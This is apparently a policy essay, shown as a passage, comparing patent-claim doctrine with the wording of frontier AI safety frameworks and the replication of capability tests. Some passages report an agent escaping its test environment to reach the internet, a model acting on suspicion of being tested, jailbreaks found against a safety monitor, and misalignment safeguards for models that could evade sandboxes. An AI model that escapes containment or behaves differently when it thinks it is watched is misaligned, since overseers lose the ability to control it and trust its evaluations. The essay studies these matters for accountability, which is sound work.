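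In *Faulkner v. Gibbs* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court limited this objection to claims that are too broad at the point of novelty, the part that makes the invention new. An inventor could still refer to a standard component by its function.

The Court had some historical reason to be concerned for later inventors. *Software Patents and the Return of Functional Claiming*, by Stanford law professor Mark Lemley (2013), describes how the Wright brothers found a way to control an aeroplane by warping the wing and turning the rudder with a single cable, but claimed any "means" of doing these things. Courts held that the patent covered Glenn Curtiss's aeroplanes, even though these had movable wing sections that the pilot worked separately from the rudder. In Lemley's account, innovation in aircraft sped up only after the government made the Wrights license their patents in 1917.

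Patent lawyers took their case against *Halliburton* to Congress, which compromised in the Patent Act of 1952. Under what is now section 112(f), an inventor may claim a "means" for doing something without describing that means in the claim, but the claim then covers only the means in the specification "and equivalents thereof." In Lemley's example, "means for processing data" seems to cover a calculator, an abacus, and a pencil and paper, but if the specification describes only an iPad, the claim covers iPads and their equivalents. Lawyers therefore came to avoid the format, and Lemley cites a count in which the share of claims using "means for" fell from 24% in 2001 to 7% by early 2013.

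### Software and the word "module"

Software patents could avoid the compromise. Section 112(f) narrows a claim to "means for calculating an alarm limit." A claim to "a computer programmed to calculate an alarm limit" has almost the same content, but courts at the time accepted "computer" as a description of a machine and let the claim cover every program that does the calculation. Lemley estimated that tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of patents took this form. He pointed out that drug companies don't claim "an arrangement of atoms that cures cancer," and he wanted software patents held to the same standard. He proposed applying section 112(f) to them, so that each patent would cover only the algorithm the inventor had disclosed and its equivalents.

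The Federal Circuit's *Richard Williamson v. Citrix Online, LLC* (2015) did part of what he wanted. The patent was for an online classroom, and one claim included a "distributed learning control module" that received messages, relayed them and coordinated the streaming of data. The court had previously applied a strong presumption that section 112(f) does not cover a claim without the word "means." The full court abandoned that strong presumption, and the judges hearing the case treated "module" as a stand-in for "means." The patent therefore had to disclose an algorithm for each of the module's tasks, whether as a formula, a flow chart or plain prose. For the coordinating task, Williamson could point only to descriptions of what the module did and pictures of the presenter's screen.

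Williamson's expert testified that he would know exactly how to program the module, but the court said this could not make up for what the patent left out. This rule is stricter than enablement, where a skilled reader's knowledge can fill gaps, and it is probably the better model when a safety commitment leaves out the test. Any competent auditor may know how to find out whether a developer's safeguards are "sufficient," but ten auditors could choose ten different tests. A developer that hasn't said in advance which test counts can wait for the results and pick the test that makes it look best.

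### Why inventors want broad claims

A patent that covers only what the inventor built is easy to get round. Karshtedt, Lemley and Seymore (2021) explain in *The Death of the Genus Claim* that a rival who may not copy a drug molecule could make a minor change to it and sell the result. Drug companies therefore also claim the genus, a group of compounds with related structures. The patent office grants such claims routinely, but Karshtedt and colleagues found that the Federal Circuit had upheld only a small minority in thirty years. It threw out three jury verdicts of more than a billion dollars each. They think the court has stopped asking the practical question of whether others could make and use the invention, and instead expects the inventor to show exactly which members of the group will work. They consider this impossible for a group of any real size.

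Lemley has thus attacked functional claims in software and defended genus claims in chemistry. The two positions are compatible, because a typical chemical genus claim identifies a structure that its members share, while a functional claim identifies only what they do. (Amgen's antibody claim was closer to the functional kind.)

Defenders of broad patent claims also argue that someone who discovers a principle has contributed more than the examples they built. Lemley partly agrees. He would not limit a software inventor to the exact code or to one make of computer, and he accepts that a new function may occasionally be the real invention. But he thinks competition drives progress in software, so a patent should not cover the function itself. Its inventor could claim quicksort, a particular method of sorting data, but not sorting in general. Google became the better search engine by doing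 the same job as its predecessors in a different way, and a patent on web search itself could have kept it out of the market.

Dowd (2023), in *Matthew J. Dowd and Professor Adam Mossoff Pen Article Concerning Genus Claims*, summarizes a less compromising defence, which credits genus claims with motivating inventors to create the lightbulb and life-saving drugs. The lightbulb is an awkward example, because Sawyer and Man's broad claim to lamp filaments would have blocked Edison's bamboo filament had it not lost in court. Karshtedt and colleagues observe that drug companies go on inventing and investing much as before, even though their genus claims usually fail when challenged. Broad claims may matter less than the industry believes, or the industry may not realize how often they fail.

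The argument about copying has a counterpart in safety commitments. Just as a rival can get around a narrowly worded patent, a developer can keep its own narrowly worded commitment without achieving the intended result. For example, if it promises only to screen requests with a particular filter, it keeps its word by running the filter, even after users have learned to beat it.

### A broad promise burdens its author

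OpenAI promised to "sufficiently minimize" risk, and the Seoul signatories promised to stay below thresholds they set themselves. Like Walker's claim, both promises describe a result without specifying a method. Such promises usually don't specify how much risk is acceptable either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

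These commitments would do badly under *Halliburton*, but much of the objection to Walker's claim was that later inventors would have had to stay away from any device that did the same job. Nobody has to stop working on safeguards because OpenAI has promised good ones. Unlike a broad patent claim, which benefits its author, a broad promise burdens its author, who has to deliver the result by whatever means it takes. If one roofer promises that a roof won't leak for ten years and another promises two layers of felt, the first promise is stronger, and the customer can check it without knowing anything about roofing.

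The roofer's promise works because everyone can recognize a leak. A promise of "sufficient" safeguards has no comparable sign of failure, and a promise that no observation could show to be broken hardly constrains whoever makes it, however broad it sounds. The main fault in these commitments is therefore that they don't say how to measure the result, which matters more than their failure to specify a method.

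Section 112(f) would be a poor remedy for the same reason. Congress limited functional patent claims to what the inventor had described. Inventors lose protection under this rule, which gives patent lawyers a reason to write more specific claims. If a regulator read safety commitments the same way, a promise of "sufficient" safeguards would mean only the safeguards in the framework and their equivalents. The developer would be better off, because it would no longer have to achieve the result. A rule meant to discourage vague promises would have to hold developers both to the safeguards they described and to the result they promised.

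It is hard to measure whether a developer has kept the risk of a rare disaster low. Suppose a developer promised to keep the yearly chance that its models contribute to a mass-casualty attack below one in ten thousand. A year without an attack would be almost no evidence that it had succeeded. Even if the risk stayed the same from year to year, it would take about 30,000 years without an attack to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below that limit. Developers therefore have to make promises about a measurable proxy, such as how often testers get past a safeguard.

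### Rules about results, methods and management

Governments face a similar choice when they regulate factories. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three approaches. A performance-based rule sets an outcome, such as a limit on emissions, and lets the firm decide how to meet it. A technology-based rule, often called prescriptive, specifies the equipment or steps the firm must use. A management-based rule requires the firm to do its own planning, which usually involves identifying hazards, choosing controls, monitoring them and keeping records.

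In their analysis, the best choice depends on how easily the government can measure outcomes and how similar the firms are. If outcomes are easy to measure, performance-based rules generally cost least, because firms can look for the cheapest solution. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, the government can identify a good technical solution and prescribe it. If neither is true, the case for management-based rules is strongest, because firms usually know much more about their operations than regulators do. The most advanced AI seems to fit this last case, since the worst outcomes are rare and the technology changes within months. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, also favour management-based regulation of AI and consider fixed guardrails unrealistic.

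American meat and poultry plants work under rules of this kind. Inspectors had long relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to list the hazards at every stage, find the points where it could control them, set a limit for each point and plan what to do when a reading exceeded the limit. Plants choose the limits themselves, as AI developers choose their capability thresholds. But the rules also hold plants responsible for results. Government inspectors can read a plant's records and take their own samples, and a plant that ships contaminated food can be in violation even if its plan looks good.

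Massachusetts adopted a weaker version to reduce the use of toxic chemicals. Firms had to write a plan and have a state-authorized planner certify it, but they didn't have to follow it, and the public couldn't see it. A safety framework that the developer may ignore would be little better, although the public can read it.

*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) warns that performance-based rules can work poorly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance, which matters to anyone drafting a measurable safety commitment. Coglianese's summary in The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), describes how Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. It also shows that firms can satisfy a test honestly while sacrificing something the test doesn't measure. When American regulators first required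 child-resistant medicine containers, many adults also struggled to open them and left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. The standard didn't require that adults be able to open them until years later.

### One commitment, written three ways

Consider an invented commitment of the usual kind:

> Before releasing a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, we will put in place safeguards sufficient to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

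An outsider can check very little here beyond whether the developer released the model and whether it had any safeguards at all. A developer that wanted to promise a measured result could write:

> Twenty outside testers, each with a biology degree and the access of an ordinary user, will spend 40 hours trying to get the model to answer ten questions about making a biological weapon. We will not release the model if any tester gets usable answers to three or more.

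Now everyone can recognize a failure. An evaluator with the questions, the marking scheme and the same access could rerun the test. The wording also makes clear that the test counts people who succeed, not single attempts.

If a share *p* of such people could beat the safeguards, the chance that twenty testers would all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>, which is still about 5% when *p* is 14%. All twenty could therefore fail even if about one attacker in seven would succeed. To rule out a share above 1% with the same confidence, the developer would need about 300 testers, and even then the calculation assumes that they are as skilled and persistent as real attackers. The developer might also train the model to refuse those ten questions in particular, so the testers should keep them secret. Or it might make the model refuse all biology questions, which would pass the test but make the model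 useless to biologists. A second limit, on how often the model refuses legitimate questions, would guard against this, as the adult test did for medicine containers.

A commitment to a named method could be much shorter:

> We will run a classifier, a separate model that detects biological weapons content, on every request and every answer, and block whatever it flags.

A promise to run a classifier on all traffic and block what it flags is probably easier to check. An auditor with access to the developer's systems could confirm that the classifier runs on all traffic and that nobody has switched off the blocking. But the auditor wouldn't learn how much dangerous material the classifier misses, and a developer that made it less sensitive would still be keeping the promise. The wording also ties the developer to one technique. If a better one came along, the developer would have to keep the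 old classifier running, rewrite the commitment or break it. Coglianese and Lazer similarly complain that technology-based rules can remove the incentive to look for something better.

The developer could instead promise a process:

> Before release, a team that did not build the safeguards will list the ways a user might get round them, test each one and record the results. A named executive will decide in writing whether to release the model, and an outside auditor may read the whole record.

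This commitment stays relevant as models change, because the team has to draw up a new list for each one. The auditor can check whether the team did its work before the release, whether its members had helped to build the safeguards, and what evidence the executive saw. An expert auditor might also notice if the list leaves out an obvious attack. But the commitment doesn't specify how bad the results must be before the executive has to refuse to approve the release, so the developer could find a serious weakness, record it accurately and still release the model.

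The meat-plant rules suggest a combination in which the developer would promise the measured result and use the process to choose and update the test, giving written reasons and making no changes after a failure. It would describe the classifier as its current way of passing, and could replace it with anything that passed the same test. The developer would still have to defend the pass mark, since nothing in the test justifies accepting two usable answers but not three, and critics would have a definite number to dispute.

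## Reading a framework for what would count as a breach

A developer can write a safety commitment so that everyone would recognize a failure, but few have. Someone who wants to know whether a company kept its word usually has to start from a paragraph of corporate prose and work out what would break it. For each commitment, there are six things to look for:

1. The trigger: what event or finding brings the promise into force?
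2. The measure: what test or standard shows whether the company has done enough?
3. The responsible person: who decides, and can anyone overrule them?
4. The deadline: by when must the company act?
5. The consequence: what must the company do if it falls short?
6. The exceptions: when may the company do something else?

The reader then asks whether two careful people who knew all the facts would agree on whether the company had broken the promise. If they wouldn't, access to the company's records won't settle the question, because they could read the same records and still disagree. This test is roughly patent law's definiteness rule applied to AI. It is also the easiest check to run, since it requires only the text and someone willing to debate its meaning.

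Breaches of some conditions in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would be easier to identify than others. Under one clause, if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Readers would agree on whether OpenAI had made a public statement, but they could disagree about what "meaningfully" means or whose safeguards are more protective. Because the clause sets no deadline for the statement, OpenAI could also lower its safeguards months before announcing the change without clearly breaching the clause.

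### How often two careful readers agree

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, came close to measuring this. They studied eight commitments that the White House obtained from fifteen AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. These included red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws), sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). None had criteria for success, so the team wrote 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments' wording and answered each one for all sixteen companies using what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

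Two members of the team separately scored all 480 combinations, giving a source and a quotation for each, and the whole team then settled the disagreements. The two had agreed on 363 combinations, or 75.6%. That is modest agreement, given that two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time, and that these two were colleagues working out shared criteria as they went. Wang and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to ambiguous wording and to the uneven detail of the companies' documents.

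In the final scores, the average company had published enough to satisfy 53% of the questions. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average there as 17% in its abstract and 23% in its results, apparently because Palantir gets zero in the first calculation and full marks in the second.

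A low score doesn't show that a company broke a commitment, because a zero means only that the team found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish such evidence. Companies also have good reason not to describe their security in detail. High scores can mislead too. The average for watermarking and other ways of marking AI-generated content was 92%, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and so could pass without doing anything. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, even though the end-to-end encryption on its platforms stops anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

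Meta and the scorers also read the commitment on information sharing differently. Meta claimed to have kept it by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the scorers counted only information that went beyond what was already public. The commitment was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments", and publishing something does share it with both. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company had met it. They also recommend that companies report on their progress, perhaps six months after signing.

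### What twelve frameworks leave open

Safety frameworks are mostly longer than the three-page White House commitments, so companies had more room to be precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026), a study for SaferAI, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. Scores on each criterion run from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we will" earns more than "we may consider". One of two researchers scored each criterion, then two more reviewed everything.

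Anthropic got 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18%), xAI and NVIDIA (16%), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%. (SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework.)

The standard is deliberately high, so the comparison between companies is more informative than the low marks themselves. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51%. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the study uses OpenAI's score of 28% as the maximum for risk analysis, even though other companies beat OpenAI on some criteria in that area. Some companies have already written much stronger versions of many of the promises that others make weakly. The gap is widest in governance, where a company that matched the best on every criterion would score 75%, while the median is 20%.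 Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies would not need to invent them.

Companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading developers have the best score on 24 of the 65 criteria. These companies may promise more because they face less pressure to deliver, which would be a less flattering explanation for part of the gap.

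The wording matters more than the totals for someone looking for breaches. The table below groups examples quoted by Stelling and colleagues according to the part of the commitment each one weakens.

| Part | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "meaningful uplift" (typical of several frameworks) | How much help from a model counts |
| Trigger | "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario (Meta) | Whether some other tool could do the same |
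| Measure | risk reduced to "moderate levels" (Meta) | What level is moderate |
| Responsible person | "appropriate governance function" (Google DeepMind) | Who has to decide |
| Deadline | "actively researching approaches" (Google DeepMind) | When, if ever, the safeguard is due |
| Consequence | "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" (xAI) | Whether the company will do anything |
| Exception | "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" (Anthropic's 2025 policy) | How far, and who could object |

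The xAI example shows that the two-reader test must also require some conduct that both readers would call a breach. Otherwise, a promise that a company "may" shut a system down would pass, because nothing the company did could break it and two careful readers would always agree about that.

All twelve frameworks are weak on how much risk the company will accept. xAI names more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither gives the probability it would tolerate, so a reader can't tell whether a one-in-ten chance of such a disaster would breach the commitment. No company scored above 10% for numerical limits on its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index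 and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also criticize the lack of numbers. The International Report's assessment is not entirely independent of the SaferAI study's, because Murray worked on both.

OpenAI ties its safeguards to what competitors do. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, and Google DeepMind added one in version 3.0 of its framework. These clauses make compliance harder to check, because an outsider has to assess the competitor as well. They could also let standards fall across the industry, with each company citing a competitor's weaker safeguards to justify lowering its own. According to Stelling and colleagues, the industry's Frontier Model Forum defends such clauses on the grounds that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals continue with weaker safeguards.

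Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments without a clear explanation. xAI's February 2025 draft said the company would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, but the August version said "we may notify". The draft also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the ones for cyber evaluations, and the August version left them out. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but the revision removed the numbers that an outsider could have compared with Grok 4's results. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as speeding up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024, and replaced this with "historical rates". It also replaced three named councils with the "appropriate governance function" in the table. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic published long explanations when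 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need more safeguards?

In the same month, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about the layout of a table. On February 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI announced in the model's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that this was the first release it was treating as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, so the company could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

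The table in the Preparedness Framework has columns for the capability threshold, the associated risk and the safeguards. In the row for High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment and adds no further condition. These safeguards protect against a model that acts against its developer's wishes, rather than a user who misuses it.

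The risk column describes two dangers. One is a large increase in the volume of cyberattacks. The other is that a model that also has "a Long-range Autonomy capability" could get past the sandboxes and monitors that OpenAI uses to control it. Long-range autonomy is roughly the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for a serious cyberattack without human direction.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026). The charge had legal stakes because California had begun in January to require major developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated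 the autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI had already conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to make the intended meaning more explicit. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said of the wording, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me."

The text supports the critics' reading better than OpenAI's, though not conclusively. The threshold column defines when the row applies, and it doesn't mention autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" is in the description of a risk, where it explains why the safeguard is on the list but doesn't obviously limit when it is required. OpenAI's reading fits the safeguard's purpose better, because the danger the safeguard addresses is largely absent if a model can't act alone for long.

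Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a "potential response" to long-range autonomy of requiring a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High in any tracked category. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in both biology and cybersecurity, and on one reading either was enough to require a report. On another reading, the entry covers only models that already have long-range autonomy, and the word "potential" means that OpenAI hadn't firmly promised anything.

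At least one outsider noticed the clause long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of High cyber capability, but qualifies this with "probably".

The two readings differ mostly in the burden of proof. An appendix to the framework gives several ways to meet the misalignment standard, including showing that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. So even if the critics are right, OpenAI might have needed no new safeguards, provided it had made a convincing case that the model lacked autonomy. On OpenAI's reading, it did not have to make that case unless it found that the model could act autonomously.

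That case would have been difficult to make. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Other evidence in the system card points both ways. US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote of "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside test of multi-stage attacks.

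OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two capabilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because its tests had not demonstrated it. If OpenAI had also asked whether it could rule out long-range autonomy, the framework might have required the safeguards on either reading. The two capabilities also overlap, because a model can qualify as High in cybersecurity by automating whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets, which is close to the framework's definition of long-range autonomy.

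If the duty applied, OpenAI would have struggled to show that it had complied. The company was monitoring internal use of its Codex models, but not in real time, and it wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, though it thought the results suggested a low propensity for misalignment.

OpenAI could have prevented most of this by adding a few words to the safeguards column, such as "whether or not the model has long-range autonomy" or "if the model also passes the following autonomy test". The two sides at first disagreed only about the trigger, but they had no agreed measure for settling that disagreement. The framework also doesn't name anyone outside OpenAI to settle such questions. If it is unclear whether a model is covered at all, OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group decides.

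The dispute has had no clear ending. In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced any action over the release since. But the danger behind the clause became more concrete that summer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and that the company had paused access to the model. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other states' attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident. They complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its testing environment was actually isolated, and that an agent had escaped through a software flaw and reached the internet.

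These events involved later models, so they don't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was unsafe, but they make it harder to treat misalignment safeguards for internal use as a formality. OpenAI has since put monitors on all agentic uses of Astra, including training and evaluation, and these monitors can trigger a security response to interrupt risky activity. Its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework would be the natural place for the clarification it promised in February.

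### Weak wording and good practice

Developers can fairly reply to complaints about their wording that a company can write vaguely and still work carefully. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had red-teamers spend 3,526 hours attacking a monitor that blocks dangerous cyber content. It reported that they found six complete universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that worked on every example they tried. The framework did not require that many hours or that much candour. The monitoring of Astra also went beyond what OpenAI had been doing in February, although the company had not yet replaced the framework.

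Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored what companies wrote, and could not tell whether a promised process was any good or whether anyone followed it. Their ranking puts Meta just above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts evidence such as safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues' scores are also dated, since they cover Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has replaced.

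A developer can also do less than its written commitments say. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report those results.

Companies are also sometimes vague in good faith, because nobody yet knows how to measure long-range autonomy well. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks look more like tools for companies to learn with than a means for outsiders to hold them to account. Companies may need such tools, but governments that write these frameworks into law are relying on them for accountability.

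Outsiders can't use the developers' reply. The public knows about the 3,526 hours only because OpenAI chose to report them. A reader can't tell a careful company from a careless one if both publish vague frameworks, which is unfair mainly to the careful one. A company with sound practices could describe most of them precisely without changing them, leaving out details that would help an attacker. But it would lose some freedom to change its mind and take on more legal risk if it fell short, which probably explains much of the vagueness.

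## Repeating a developer's capability tests

Outsiders can check a developer's capability scores by running the same test again, but small choices about how to run it can change the result. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o1 and its successor, o3, both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer to each question. The test's creator, SecureBio, later ran a harder version that requires a model to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

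Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) made the comparison in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They suggest that the easier form may have reached its ceiling and could no longer separate the two models. SecureBio recommended the harder form only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored its advice. The two question sets also differed slightly, so the retest was not a strict repetition. Nobody appears to have tried to reproduce all the dangerous-capability results in a developer's report.

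### What a second team would need

A team repeating a developer's tests first needs the exact version of the model that the developer tested. Developers often test several, including early versions and versions without safeguards. A model that refuses questions about pathogens will score badly even if it could answer them correctly. If a developer tests only the version with safeguards, the results will understate how dangerous the model would be after a successful jailbreak.

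The team also needs the tasks, the prompts and any tools the model could use, such as a web browser or a program for running code. It needs to know how hard the developer tried to draw out the model's ability, a process evaluators call elicitation. This can include writing better prompts, giving the model more time to reason and training it further on similar tasks. If the developer made little effort, a low score may reflect that more than the model's ability.

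The number of attempts can matter as much as the prompts. A model that solves a task on 10% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time, if the attempts are independent. A developer that counts first attempts and an outsider that counts any success in ten would report very different scores for the same model. Differences in grading also affect scores. Anyone can mark multiple-choice answers, but longer answers need expert graders or another AI model. The outsider then has to know what instructions the graders had and how often they agreed.

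To interpret the score, readers need a comparison with people. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini came out ahead on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the others. (For the virology test, the experts had taken the harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

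The Frontier Model Forum describes another test, in which developers compare how novices perform with and without a model's help in a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack. To repeat it, a second team would have to recruit new novices with a similar background, which costs far more than rerunning a set of questions.

Finally, the team needs to know what score would mean that the model had reached the capability threshold. If the developer never specified that score, the team could reproduce the developer's results exactly and still not know whether the developer should have acted.

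### How much model reports disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns requirements like these into a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups, which cover the threat, how the test is built and graded, elicitation, results, comparison with people, and interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so no single test has to meet all 28. If a detail would help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

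STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that even a highly detailed report may not let others replicate every result, because the model version, the tools or the test itself may be private. A reviewer using STREAM therefore checks the developer's report without repeating the test.

Reed and colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed of the time. Two analysts separately scored most of the tests, the whole team settled disagreements, and the companies could comment before the scores became final. The table shows how many of the applicable criteria each report at least partly met.

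| Report | Test | Criteria met at least partially |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Much of this would be easy to improve. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one company had given at least a partial answer, which the others could copy. No company met the other seven. None printed a sample question, described its elicitation in full or specified what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. Outsiders need the elicitation details to repeat the test properly, and they can't tell which new results would matter unless they know what would disprove the conclusion.

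The Opus 4 report shows why a sample question is useful. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, including "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". A reader can't tell whether the questions call for facts or planning, or how detailed a good answer has to be. One example, with any dangerous content removed, would clarify most of this while keeping the other 32 secret.

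All three reports came out before STREAM did, so these scores may not reflect how companies report today. A good score also would not show that the results are right. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) separately rates how well a developer documents a claim and how much confidence the evidence warrants. A claim gets a high confidence rating only if the methods and thresholds are public and outsiders have meaningfully challenged or replicated the work. A company could meet every STREAM criterion without meeting those conditions.

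### The *Wands* factors and a current system card

US courts use the eight *Wands* factors to decide whether a patent leaves its readers too much experimentation. The same factors can show how much work a system card leaves to an outsider who wants to repeat its tests. Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, includes a measure of how often the model acts on a suspicion that it is being tested. This measures a tendency rather than a dangerous capability, but an outsider would repeat it in the same way.

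*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a method in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews transcripts from an automated audit. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the model's suspicion of being tested shaped something it chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. An outsider might want to confirm the 43% figure.

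1. **Amount of experimentation.** The outsider would have to generate similar transcripts, read the model's internal states and score the results. Customers can't see those internal states, so no amount of effort would be enough without special access.
2. **Guidance.** Anthropic defines the trait and explains what the bands of scores mean. But cheema finds the wording confusing and the disclosure of results incomplete, and concludes that it is unclear how common the trait is.
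3. **Working examples.** A few scored transcripts, with the evidence from inside the model, would show an outsider where a 5 ends and a 6 begins.
4. **Nature of the test.** The score is a judgement about what influenced a choice, which is harder to repeat than marking multiple-choice answers.
5. **Existing knowledge.** Researchers have published ways of reading models' internal states, but an outsider can't assume that a different tool would produce the same scores.
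6. **Skill.** The competent outsider here is an interpretability researcher, a rarer specialist than someone who can run a benchmark.
7. **Predictability.** The share depends on how realistic the audit scenarios are. Two careful teams with different scenarios could get quite different figures.
8. **Breadth.** The narrow claim is that 43% of these transcripts scored 6 or more. A broader claim, that Anthropic's audits still show how the model behaves in ordinary use, would need evidence of how suspicion changes its behaviour. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of that.

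Courts weigh the factors together instead of counting them. For the public, the first factor is decisive here, because nobody could confirm the figure from the card alone. A team inside Anthropic with the original transcripts, the tools and the judge's instructions could probably rescore the transcripts as routine work. Whether this result can be checked therefore depends almost entirely on what access Anthropic offers.

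### When two honest tests disagree

Even with full access, a second team will rarely get exactly the same score. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once a model can solve 50% of a certain class of hacking tasks. The model solves 45 of the 100 tasks the developer tries, but 56 of another 100 tasks of the same kind tried by an outsider. The two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so it is unclear whether the developer was wrong to go without the safeguards.

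If the tasks are a random sample from the class, the usual approximate 95% interval for a share *p* measured on *n* tasks is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

This gives about 35–55% for the developer and 46–66% for the outsider. The ranges overlap, and both include 50%. A gap of 11 points or more would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the two teams were measuring the same underlying ability. The results don't clearly conflict, even though they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

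The analysis would be different if both teams had used the same 100 tasks. If the outsider's run solved the developer's 45 and 11 more, chance would be a poor explanation, because it would produce such a one-sided difference only about once in a thousand times. But if the outsider's run solved 30 tasks that the developer's run had missed, and missed 19 that the developer's run had solved, the totals would still be 45 and 56, and chance could plausibly explain the gap. The outsider can tell these cases apart only if the developer shares its result for each task as well as the total.

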